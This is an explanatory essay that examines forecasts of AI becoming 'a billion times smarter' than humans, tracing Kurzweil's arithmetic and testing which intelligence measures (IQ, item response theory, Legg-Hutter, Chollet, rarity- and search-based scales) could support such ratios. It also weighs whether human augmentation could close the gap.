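# What "billions of times smarter" would mean, and whether human augmentation could close the gap with AI

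## Where the claim comes from and what it compares

Superintelligence means a system that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Several well-known forecasters expect one by the middle of this century, and some predict it will be ten thousand or a billion times smarter than people. These figures appear in books, podcasts and shareholder meetings, usually without a unit. Some forecasters also expect people to keep pace through augmentation, which means any lasting increase in a person's mental abilities, whether through biology, devices, software or replacing brain tissue.

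The "billion times" figure is best known from Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's lab for long-shot projects. According to the blurb of his book *Scary Smart* (2021), AI will be a billion times more intelligent than humans by 2049. An interviewer for Thought Economics repeats that year, while the property-finance firm Walker & Dunlop gives 2045 in its account of a conversation with him. A reviewer for the IET, the British engineering institution, says only that it will happen by the middle of the century, and repeats Gawdat's comparison of AI to Einstein and people to flies.

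In the Thought Economics interview, Gawdat argues that AI's power doubles every year and will soon be out of human reach. He is imprecise about the ratio. At one point he supposes that humans are twice as smart as great apes and have 1 percent of the machines' intelligence, which would make the machines a hundred times smarter than people, far short of a billion. In August 2025, in *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* on The Diary of a CEO, he called his book "shockingly accurate", but nobody can yet check a forecast for the 2040s.

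Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, foresees a smaller gap, with machines 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person alive, as Daniel (2024) reported in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026, he still defined superintelligence by the factor of 10,000 but compared it with "a human" rather than the most intelligent one, according to Mint's *I have become greedier*. Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an 'Insult,' Delays Retiring* reports that he told the same meeting superintelligence would not replace people and would "help humans evolve". Son has a financial interest in the outcome, since SoftBank has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI.

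Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, applies the multiplication to people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode, he puts the gain at "many millions fold". The website for his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes a millionfold gain from connecting brains to the cloud. The largest figure is a thousand times the smallest, but the date stays at 2045. Gawdat calls this kind of merger "wishful thinking" because he thinks a machine so much smarter than people would see a biological body as a burden and decline the connection. His objection is about what machines would choose and leaves open whether the connection would work.

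### Kurzweil's arithmetic

The figure of a billion goes back to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In *A singularity q + a*, from the same year, Kurzweil (2005) wrote that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". Gawdat very probably took the number from Kurzweil. In a January 2022 newspaper article, which the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio cites in *Superintelligence*, Gawdat promises 20,000 years of progress this century instead of 100, and *A singularity q + a* contains almost the same sentence.

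Kurzweil starts from the brain. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he estimates that a computer would need about 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second to reproduce what all the regions of one brain do. He rounds humanity up to ten billion people, which gives 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second for every human brain together. The remaining steps are in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by a research group that studies AI forecasts. By the mid-2040s, Kurzweil expects, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second, and the world will be spending at least $10<sup>12</sup> a year on computation. A year's spending therefore buys

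$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{26} = 10^{35}$$

calculations per second, and dividing by the human total of 10<sup>26</sup> leaves 10<sup>9</sup>, a billion.

That billion is the number of $1,000 purchases in a trillion-dollar budget. Kurzweil picks the moment when $1,000 buys exactly as much computation as all human brains combined, so the two 10<sup>26</sup>s cancel. If the world spent ten times as much, that year's machines would be ten billion times "more powerful", even though each machine would be the same.

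The result also depends heavily on the figure for one brain. The appendix gives a second estimate, for a simulation that captures the finer behaviour of each neuron and connection. Multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, 10<sup>2</sup> transactions per second and 10<sup>3</sup> calculations per transaction gives 10<sup>19</sup> calculations per second. With that figure, the human total rises to 10<sup>29</sup> and the ratio falls from a billion to a million.

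The date is softer than it looks, too. The appendix has $1,000 buying the human total only around 2049. Kurzweil fits the price of computing in the twentieth century with the formula

$$S = 10^{\,6.00 \times \left(\frac{20.40}{6.00}\right)^{(\text{year}-1900)/100} \,-\, 11.00}$$

where *S* is calculations per second per $1,000. For 2045 the formula yields about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so that a trillion dollars would buy some 24 million times the human total. The formula also builds in acceleration. It runs from 10<sup>16</sup> in 2023 to 10<sup>26</sup> in 2049, which is 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every nine months or so, where Kurzweil put the pace of 2005 at one a year. A forecast in round powers of ten can absorb a slip of four years. It is harder to shrug off the dependence on growth that keeps speeding up for decades.

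Kurzweil compares the computers produced in one year with the whole of humanity, measured in calculations per second. Later versions changed both the measure and the comparison. Gawdat and Son speak of being "smarter", and Son compares AI with a single person. Measured against a single brain, Kurzweil's 10<sup>35</sup> is a factor of 10<sup>19</sup>, which is ten billion times larger than the billion people usually quote. A billion times one brain is 10<sup>25</sup> calculations per second, which would cost $100 at his prices for the mid-2040s. As a statement about hardware, "a billion times one human" is therefore far more modest than what Kurzweil wrote. His arithmetic covers only calculations per second, so it doesn't support the newer claim about intelligence.

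AI Impacts finds several gaps in Kurzweil's original argument. He uses the billionfold figure to date the "singularity", his word for a profound and disruptive change in human capability, but the group sees no reason why that change should wait until computation reaches that level. By his own figures, the computers built each year in the early 2030s would already match the computation of all humanity, which might be disruptive enough. AI Impacts suggests that the billionfold figure at most marks a point by which something disruptive should have happened. The group also notes that he counts the computers built in a year, although his argument calls for the total in use. It expects the two to be fairly close if hardware lasts only a few years.

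The other two gaps matter more for the question of who is smarter. Kurzweil lists advantages of machines, such as accuracy and the ability to run at peak capacity all the time, and AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't give a machine the advantage overall. He also argues that software will improve quickly but doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware, so a reader can't tell whether it will arrive in time. Kurzweil calls hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expects the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. AI Impacts last revised its page in December 2020, before the present generation of AI models. The software objection is now somewhat weaker as a doubt about timing, but the step from more computation to more intelligence is as unsupported as it was in 2005.

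Bengio objects to the whole forecast in his response to the article in the Montreal daily *La Presse* that had repeated the "billion times smarter" line. He writes that AI researchers disagree about the future pace of progress and that there is no scientific basis for predicting it, because a field can stall for a long time, as physics has over the unification of its forces, or advance quickly after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He thinks people should be warier of such predictions the more precise they look. He also dismisses Gawdat as a former "office manager at Google", which understates Gawdat's job and doesn't refute his claim.

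Bengio sees no reason why people could not build machines as smart as themselves, since brains are complex machines and prove that this level of intelligence is possible. He is also confident that AI smarter than people is possible, because machines could avoid some of the biases that evolution left in human reasoning and will have more data and memory. But he calls "wildly more intelligent" AI far from certain, partly because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow. He therefore disagrees with Gawdat about the size of the gap and the date, and doesn't ask what quantity would be a billion times greater.

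### Inputs, abilities and outcomes

"Times smarter" can compare inputs, abilities or outcomes. An input is a resource used in thinking, such as computation, memory or time. An ability is skill at solving problems. An outcome is a result in the world, such as a patient cured, a war won or a theorem proved. Raising one doesn't necessarily raise the others. A student who works ten times as many hours on a proof has put in ten times the input, is perhaps a little better at mathematics by the end, and may or may not have the proof.

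Ratios of inputs such as calculations per second are easy to state because these quantities have a true zero. Outcomes can often be counted too, but many have a ceiling. For example, a doctor who already diagnoses nine patients in ten correctly can't be right twice as often. Ability is harder to express as a ratio because it has no obvious unit (no test gives an IQ of 100 billion), and ability is what most people take "smarter" to mean.

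| Claim | Factor | Doublings | Quantity | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | computation bought in one year | all human brains together |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | 1,000,000 | 20 | intelligence of people connected to the cloud | people today |
| Gawdat | 1,000,000,000 | 30 | "intelligence" | humans |
| Daniel, on Son | 10,000 | 13 | "smartness" | the most intelligent person |

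Only the first row has a unit. Gawdat describes intelligence as the ability to comprehend complex concepts, solve problems and plan ahead, but the yearly doubling he cites is a pattern in inputs. To connect the two, he would need a rule for how much ability each doubling of computation adds.

The column of doublings is there because thirty is easier to picture than a billion. Thirty doublings multiply a quantity by 1.07 billion. Kurzweil uses the same conversion when he says that a quantity that doubles every year grows a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. Once somebody has measured the doubling rate, we can also calculate how long the growth takes. At one doubling every four months, a billionfold increase takes ten years.

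### Three questions about closing the gap

People might raise their own ability in four main ways. Biological methods change the brain through drugs, embryo selection or gene editing. Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain or write signals into it. People can also work with an AI without changing their brains, as many now do every day. Brain emulation would replace the brain with a computer simulation of it, detailed enough to reproduce the person's thinking.

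Whether any of these could "close the gap" depends on whether AI keeps improving in the meantime. Suppose first that AI reaches some level and stays there. People would then need a gain of a certain size, and it wouldn't matter how slowly they got it. If Son's 10,000 were a measurable quantity and AI stopped at that point, just over thirteen doublings of human ability would be enough, even if they took two centuries.

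Whether augmented people could close a growing gap depends on how fast each side improves. Suppose AI is ahead by *n* doublings and gains *a* more each year, while augmented people gain *h*. People catch up after *n*/(*h* − *a*) years if *h* is larger than *a*, and never if it isn't. With AI thirty doublings ahead and doubling yearly, people who doubled their ability every six months would need thirty years to catch up. People who doubled theirs every two years would be thirty-five doublings behind after a decade, despite becoming thirty-two times more able. If AI keeps improving faster than people, a single large gain in human ability narrows the gap only temporarily. A thousandfold gain, far beyond anything medicine offers, would offset about ten years of progress by an AI that doubles every year.

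If AI has no known limit, the promise that people will keep up means that augmentation could close a gap of any size. That requires a method with no ceiling of its own, as well as a fast enough rate of improvement. A method that can raise human ability at most a thousandfold cannot close a larger gap, however fast it works. Kurzweil's merger is meant to avoid such a ceiling. In the first chapter of the 2005 book, hosted by The Kurzweil Library, he regards biological intelligence as "essentially fixed in capacity" and expects the nonbiological part of a person's intelligence to double every year, to predominate from the 2030s, and to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. On those figures, the machine part would account for practically all of the gain. Whether the person would then have closed the gap, or only been attached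 to something that did, depends on what the biological part still contributes.

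## Which measures of intelligence allow "times smarter"

To say that one thing has twice as much of something as another, we need a scale with a true zero, meaning none of the quantity, and a unit that stays the same size all the way up. Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at a convenient point instead, so the ratio of two temperatures depends on the scale. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and gives 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.04. On this scale, 200 kelvin is twice the temperature of 100 kelvin. A thin gas in a sealed box presses twice as hard on the walls, and the ratio is the same on the Rankine scale, which also starts at absolute zero.

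In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by what people may do with the numbers. An ordinal scale supports only ranking, like places in a race. On an interval scale, differences can also be compared. The step from 20°C to 40°C is twice the step from 10°C to 20°C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. Saying that one value is several times another makes sense only on a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. We can test a claim about an interval scale by moving the zero, which loses no information. If the claim changes, it was only about the numbering.

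Ability might still get a ratio scale one day. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that people settled many physical units by agreement rather than finding them in nature. Kelvin proposed his absolute temperature scale in 1848, more than a century after Fahrenheit's thermometers appeared.

A measure needs a unit of fixed size as well as a true zero to support "times smarter". The number of right answers on a test has a true zero but no fixed unit. Suppose one person answers 40 of 60 questions correctly and another answers 20, which looks like twice the ability. If the examiner adds 40 questions that both find trivial, the scores become 80 and 60, and the ratio falls to 1.33. The unit is one question, and how much ability it represents depends on which questions the examiner wrote.

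### IQ

The "quotient" in IQ is left over from a real ratio. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as a typical nine-year-old scored 150. That breaks down for adults, because a typical 60-year-old doesn't have twice the ability of a typical 30-year-old. Modern tests keep the name and drop the division. The publisher gives the test to a sample of perhaps a few thousand people, ranks them, and converts each rank into a position on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

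$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above the mean a score must be to exceed that share of people on a normal curve. Someone who outscores 84 percent of people has a *z* of 1 and an IQ of 115, and outscoring 97.7 percent corresponds to a *z* of 2 and an IQ of 130.

An IQ score therefore expresses a person's rank, and the number of people alive limits how high it can go. The highest-ranked of 8.2 billion people has a *z* of about 6.33, which is an IQ of 195. Tests usually stop at around 160. Only about one person in 32,000 reaches that level, so a sample of a few thousand will probably include nobody who does.

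Gawdat has nevertheless spoken of a machine with an IQ of 1,600, and in 2017 Son spoke of 1,000 times the average IQ, which would be 100,000. People arrive at such figures by multiplying an IQ as if it were a length. An IQ of 1,600 lies 100 standard deviations above the mean, which on the normal curve means one person in about 10<sup>2174</sup>. The observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. For an IQ of 100,000, the figure is one person in a number with more than nine million digits. No population could be large enough for anyone to hold these ranks.

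The IQ scale also has no true zero. About one person in 76 billion would have an IQ of zero, and that person would still have some ability. Publishers could equally well have chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, as the OECD originally did for PISA, its international tests of 15-year-olds. On that scale, IQs of 100 and 130 would become 500 and 700, and someone who was "1.3 times as smart" would be "1.4 times as smart".

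Publishers also reset the mean IQ to 100 whenever they test a new sample. Even if augmentation made everybody vastly more able, the average would be 100 again after the next revision. IQ is therefore nearly useless for tracking the progress of a whole species, though it is useful for comparing people with their contemporaries.

Psychologists still argue over whether IQ is an interval scale, meaning that the step from 100 to 115 is as large, in ability, as the step from 130 to 145. Defenders such as Arthur Jensen have argued that ability, like height, roughly follows a normal curve. If so, fitting people's ranks to that curve recovers equal steps. Defenders can add that school grades and job performance rise with IQ roughly in a straight line. Joel Michell objected in *Measurement in Psychology* (1999) that psychologists had assumed mental attributes to be quantities without testing the assumption.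 The bell shape of IQ scores is weak evidence against him, because test publishers choose questions and convert scores in ways that produce it. His objection is hard to answer from IQ data alone. But even if the defenders are right, an interval scale doesn't permit "times smarter" either.

### Scores that only compare

Item response theory improves on ranks. It is a statistical method that places test-takers and questions on one scale, using the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, a test-taker of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

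$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Differences in ability therefore have a definite meaning, but the zero point is arbitrary because the formula depends only on θ − *b*. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

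Elo ratings in chess work much like this. A lead of 400 rating points means that the stronger player is expected to score ten game points for every one the weaker player scores. A player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400, because the chess federation could add 1,400 to everyone's rating, which would lower the ratio from 2 to 1.5 without changing any predictions.

Comparing odds gives a ratio on such scales. "A billion times better" could mean that a machine's odds of solving any given problem are a billion times a person's. If a person would solve a problem about once in a billion attempts, the machine would solve it about half the time. This is a lead of 20.7 units in the formula above, or 3,600 Elo points. The claim would be clear if the curve kept its shape over so wide a range, but checking that would take billions of attempts. The psychometrician Frederic Lord also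 noted in the 1970s that test results don't determine the scale by themselves. A statistician can stretch the upper end of the scale, bend the curve to match, and predict exactly the same answers.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this kind of method to AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, so that even models that took different tests can be compared. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, the later o1 at 142.3, and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. These scores let us say that the step from GPT-4 to o1 (16.5 points) was about twice the step from o1 to GPT-5 (7.7 points), but not that GPT-5 is 1.19 times as capable as GPT-4 (150 divided by 125.8).

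METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. This length, called the model's time horizon, is expressed as the time a skilled human would need for the task. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long. A correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to a fifth, which could reduce the factor to about 49. Minutes are on a ratio scale, with a true zero, so "61 times" is a valid comparison of task lengths.

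It doesn't follow that GPT-5 is 61 times smarter. A task that takes a person 61 times as long need not be 61 times as hard, because it may be a long chain of easy steps. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a model may have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. In that case the horizon is a half-life, and we can work out how often each model gets through a single minute. GPT-4 would manage it 82 percent of the time and GPT-5 99.7 percent of the time, an improvement of 1.2 times. The same progress therefore gives very different ratios:

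| Quantity | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, as published | 125.8 | 150 | 1.19 |
| ECI, if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score | 25.8 | 50 | 1.94 |
| ECI, if Epoch AI subtracted 125 from every score | 0.8 | 25 | 31 |
| METR time horizon, in minutes | 3.5 | 214 | 61 |
| Chance of getting through one minute, in Ord's model | 82.0% | 99.7% | 1.2 |

The ECI ratios differ because the zero is arbitrary. The last two rows both have a true zero, but their ratios still differ by a factor of 50 because they measure different things. Somebody could report the horizon to get a large number or the reliability to get a small one, and either would be arithmetically correct.

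### A formula with a ceiling

The most ambitious attempt to define intelligence for any system at all does have a zero. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, collected definitions by psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

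The agent π can be a person, an animal or a program. Each environment μ is a situation that gives rewards. It can be as small as noughts and crosses or as large as a world, as long as a computer program can describe it. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments.

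Agents with narrow skills score low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a lot of reward at chess and little in any other environment, so Legg and Hutter expect it to score very low. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards would score higher than an agent that acts at random, because almost every environment has some regularity the program could use. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score.

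That highest score cannot exceed 1. The programs that describe the environments belong to a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the weights 2<sup>−K</sup> add up to at most 1. No agent collects more than 1 in any environment, so its weighted total can't exceed 1.

The ceiling limits how far one agent can outscore another. If a person scores 0.1, no machine can score more than ten times as much. A billionfold lead is possible only over an agent that scores below one billionth. Full reward in a single environment with a 29-bit description adds 2<sup>−29</sup>, or almost two billionths, to an agent's score. So no machine could outscore an agent a billionfold if that agent had mastered even one such environment, even if it failed at everything else. Legg and Hutter expect people to work out how extremely simple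 environments behave and exploit them, but they think only experiments could show how well people do in complex ones.

A believer in vast superintelligence could reply, with some justification, that the fault lies in the measure. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, so a machine could be far better than people at something as complex as running a laboratory and score almost no higher. The formula therefore doesn't rule out an enormous advantage in complex environments, but that advantage can't appear as a large multiple in the score.

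Two more problems keep the measure theoretical. No computer can calculate *K*, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The score also depends on the reference machine, the abstract computer whose programs' lengths we measure in bits. Legg and Hutter concede that switching machines can change the relative intelligence of two agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), however, Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective, because nothing in the theory prevents a perverse choice of machine.

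### Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison

All the measures so far score performance regardless of how an agent achieved it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that this confuses intelligence with skill. With unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can make a system as skilled as they like. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because they had to learn the game with a mind that could have learned other things, but we can't make the same inference about a chess program. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills.

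He sets three conditions for comparing the intelligence of a machine and a person. Both must be able to learn the same range of tasks. The comparison must fix a level of skill that both can reach, and both should start with similar prior knowledge, since it is impractical to measure exactly how much each has. Under these conditions, the more intelligent one is the one that needs less experience, on average, to reach the fixed level. Comparing the highest skill each attains does not measure which is more intelligent.

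Experience can be measured on a ratio scale, so one learner could be ten times as efficient as another in this sense. But there is little room for a billionfold improvement on tasks that people already learn quickly. In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver has to work out how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. Each puzzle comes with 3.3 worked examples on average, and he reports that people solve most of the puzzles on the first try. If a person learns the rule from three examples, a rival who needs only one is three times as efficient. A rival a billion times as efficient would have to learn it from three billionths of an example, which is impossible. Chollet's measure is finer because it counts the information in the examples rather than the examples themselves, but the solver still needs some minimum of information to identify the rule.

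Forecasters who promise a machine a billion times smarter usually mean that it will do things no person could ever do, but Chollet's requirement of a shared skill level excludes those tasks. He accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal. A patient, for example, doesn't care how efficiently a machine learned medicine. But a forecaster who measures skill for this reason is comparing outcomes, and should count them directly, such as the number of patients cured.

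### Ratio scales built on rarity

Two recent projects aim to build a ratio scale for ability itself. José Hernández-Orallo, who has worked on measuring machine intelligence since the 1990s, contributed to both.

One starts from ADeLe, a framework from 2025 that rates how much a test question demands of the person or machine answering it. It has 18 dimensions, among them knowledge, attention and "volume" (roughly, how much material there is to get through). Each runs from level 0, which nearly everybody can manage, to 5 and above. Each level was supposed to be ten times rarer than the one below, but this was a rule of thumb. Romero and colleagues set out to replace it with measured values. They want level *n* to mean that one person in *B<sup>n</sup>* would succeed, out of the whole world population, with a base *B* that they estimate for each dimension. As a formula, with *p* for the share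 of people who succeed,

$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

The researchers took questions with known human success rates from five sources, including PISA, the UK Biobank health study and TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. None of these sampled the whole world, so they described each sample to a language model and asked it to estimate how humanity would have done. They then fitted a line through the average difficulty at each level to get the base.

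The base *B* is about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 5.1 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension. By these figures, one person in 33,000 would succeed at level 3 in volume, compared with one in 133 in knowledge. A base of 1 means that people succeed at higher levels as often as at lower ones, so the comprehension levels hardly measure difficulty. The fitted line for understanding other minds sloped the wrong way, which Romero and colleagues attribute to having too few questions.

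The results depend heavily on the language models' estimates. To check them, the team gave the models results from one subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to predict the result for all test-takers. On a set of open-access reasoning tests called ICAR, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS they were off by 12 to 16, and correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup results correlated with the full results at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments apparently made the predictions worse on that test. Estimating results for all humanity also requires more extrapolation than using one group of pupils to predict results for the rest.

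Romero and colleagues describe the levels as ratio scales in Stevens's sense. That seems too strong, because level 0 is what nearly everyone can do, and a creature with less ability than that still has some. The formula measures rarity on a ratio scale, so it has the same problem as IQ. With a base of 10, a task that only one living person can do is just below level 10. If no one can do the task, *p* is zero and the formula has no finite value. The scale could measure precisely how far a machine is above the typical person, but only up to the best human, where superintelligence is supposed to begin.

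### Ratio scales built on search

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) measures intelligence without needing a population of test-takers. In its test, C-test ONE, published in October 2026, test-takers give the next five terms of a sequence. An item's difficulty is the amount of searching needed to find the rule behind the sequence. This avoids a weakness of item response theory, which estimates difficulty from who succeeds and so can't grade a problem that nobody has solved yet.

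Picture a solver that tries out possible rules, starting with the simplest. If the right rule takes *c* bits to write down, the solver has to go through about 2<sup>*c*</sup> candidates. If running the rule takes τ steps, the whole search takes about 2<sup>*c*</sup> × τ steps, and the logarithm of that number is the difficulty in bits:

$$Kt = \min_{p}\left\{\, c(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \,\right\}$$

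The minimum is over all rules *p* that produce the right continuation, and each additional bit in the quantity doubles the time needed to find such a rule. The quantity is named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, and Legg and Hutter had already proposed it in 2006 as a more tractable substitute for *K*.

To count bits, Hernández-Orallo uses a small language model as his reference machine. Rules are written in English, and the lower the probability the model assigns to a phrase, the more bits the phrase takes. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten bits. The model is given the opening terms of the sequence first, so a rule has to supply only the information that can't be predicted from those terms.

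One item alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, Monday, 2 stars, sour, Tuesday. The first 13 terms include only four of the five tastes. Without help, the reference model got the stars and days right but repeated "sweet" where "umami" should have come. The hint "5 basic tastes" corrected this. The hint accounts for 31.6 bits, and the 1,184 tokens (pieces of text) the model generated in reaching the answer add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits.

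A larger model, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote 151 such items, of which 107 passed a check that the stated rule reliably produces the same sequence. The next filter removed items with more than one reasonable answer. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c* (each letter appears once more than the last) or with *d* (one *a*, then every letter twice). That left 71 items for the main reference model, Qwen3-14B, which could confirm a rule for 51 of them by running it. Twelve other models took the test, with three attempts per item. A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results falls to 50 percent.

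The scale works largely as intended. Across the 51 items, difficulty correlated with success at −0.79. The length in characters of the rule as first written did nearly as well, at −0.68, so the theory so far predicts success only slightly better than a crude count, although its advantage was clearer among the harder items. The scale and ECI ranked the ten models that have both scores similarly, with a correlation of 0.76. This is encouraging because the two measures work so differently, but ten models is a small sample.

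The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had an ability of roughly 160 bits. If "a billion times smarter" means a billion times more search, a solver at that level would gain one bit for each of thirty doublings and reach 190 bits, an increase of less than a fifth. A solver with a billion times as many bits would instead solve problems of 160 billion bits, whose rules would fill about 20 gigabytes even in their shortest form.

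The same data can also produce figures far larger than a billion. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from October 2025, comes out at about 87 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol has only 1.8 times as many bits, but the difference of 73 bits corresponds to about 10<sup>22</sup> times the search. It would make little sense to call GPT-5.6 Sol 10<sup>22</sup> times smarter, because the search is theoretical. A model that recognises a pattern doesn't go through the candidates one by one.

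It is still unclear whether bits of ability form a ratio scale. If they do, changing the reference model should change only the size of the unit, as with kelvin and rankine, and not move the zero. Hernández-Orallo compared the twelve abilities under three reference models and found them close to proportional, with no clear shift in the zero. Abilities were about 1.46 times as large under Qwen3-8B as under the stronger Qwen3-14B. This supports saying that one model has twice the bits of another, at least on these items, though he calls it "just an empirical check". But how much a billionfold search adds relative to a model's ability depends on the reference model. Under Qwen3-8B, GPT-5.6 Sol has about 240 bits, which is beyond the hardest item Qwen3-8B could confirm, and the 30 bits from a billionfold search would add an eighth to its ability, instead of a fifth under Qwen3-14B.

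The test is also narrow. It contains only sequences, in English and mostly about Western culture, and being good at continuing them is quite different from being good at research or politics. Only ten items lie above 190 bits, where the test would have to measure superintelligence. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, but with so few items, its true success rate at this level could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because Hernández-Orallo counted refusals and unfinished answers as wrong. He tested no people, so his results can't show how many times higher a machine scores than a human.

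## How far machines can exceed brains in speed, computation and communication

Speeds, operations and bits all have a true zero, so a machine can have a billion times as much of something as a brain does. The best-known ratios come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that also appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor's clock ticks about 2 billion times, or ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second. Light, which can carry signals between processors, travels at 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times as fast.

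### From clock ticks to words

Neither figure measures the speed of thought. Anything a brain does in under a second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps, as Bostrom notes, so the brain has to do a vast number of things at once. A computer needs a great many clock cycles to do anything that resembles thinking.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* works through an example with the A100, an Nvidia chip that ticks 1.41 billion times per second. A language model writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Each token takes about 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence, because each multiplication uses the result of the one before. If the chip is to work efficiently, a multiplication takes at least 100 microseconds. A token therefore takes at least 20 milliseconds, and the model can write no more than 50 tokens per second. In those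 20 milliseconds the clock ticks 28 million times, which uses up the entire ten-million-fold advantage. (A token involves far more work than one firing of a neuron, so it doesn't follow that the brain is faster.)

Measured speeds are still of this order. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* gives 52 tokens per second for Claude Opus 5 and 104 for GPT-5.6 Terra, both at their highest reasoning settings, or roughly 39 and 78 words per second. A fast typist manages about one word per second and an ordinary reader about four, so these models write 40 to 80 times as fast as people type and 10 to 20 times as fast as people read. The fastest model in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) is Inception's Mercury 2, at 1,075 tokens per second, compared with 358 for the runner-up. Mercury 2 refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order.

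Finished work is a better comparison than typing, but it has to include the person's thinking time and the model's reasoning. Suppose a person drafts 2,000 words in an eight-hour day, and a model produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it writes a draft of the same length. At 52 tokens per second, the model takes about four minutes, so it is about 120 times as fast. The gap in reading is wider, because a model can process the words of a document in parallel. A 100,000-word novel takes a person about seven hours and a model usually less than a minute. Longer texts do delay the model's first word. In Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling*, this delay grew almost in proportion to the input for two Claude models, and faster than that for two GPT-5.6 models.

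Language models can draft a page in ten seconds and are tens or hundreds of times as fast as people at language tasks. This makes it hard to accept the conclusion of the post about clock speeds that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. Ordinary computers have a far larger advantage in arithmetic. They multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people do, but that doesn't make them ten billion times smarter.

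Future hardware could be much faster. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), assumes that imitating one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. Transistors switch billions of times per second and neurons fire about a hundred times, so a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. The argument concerns what physics permits once somebody knows which circuits to build. It also leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, although according to the supplement this probably takes few enough sequential steps that the conclusion still holds.

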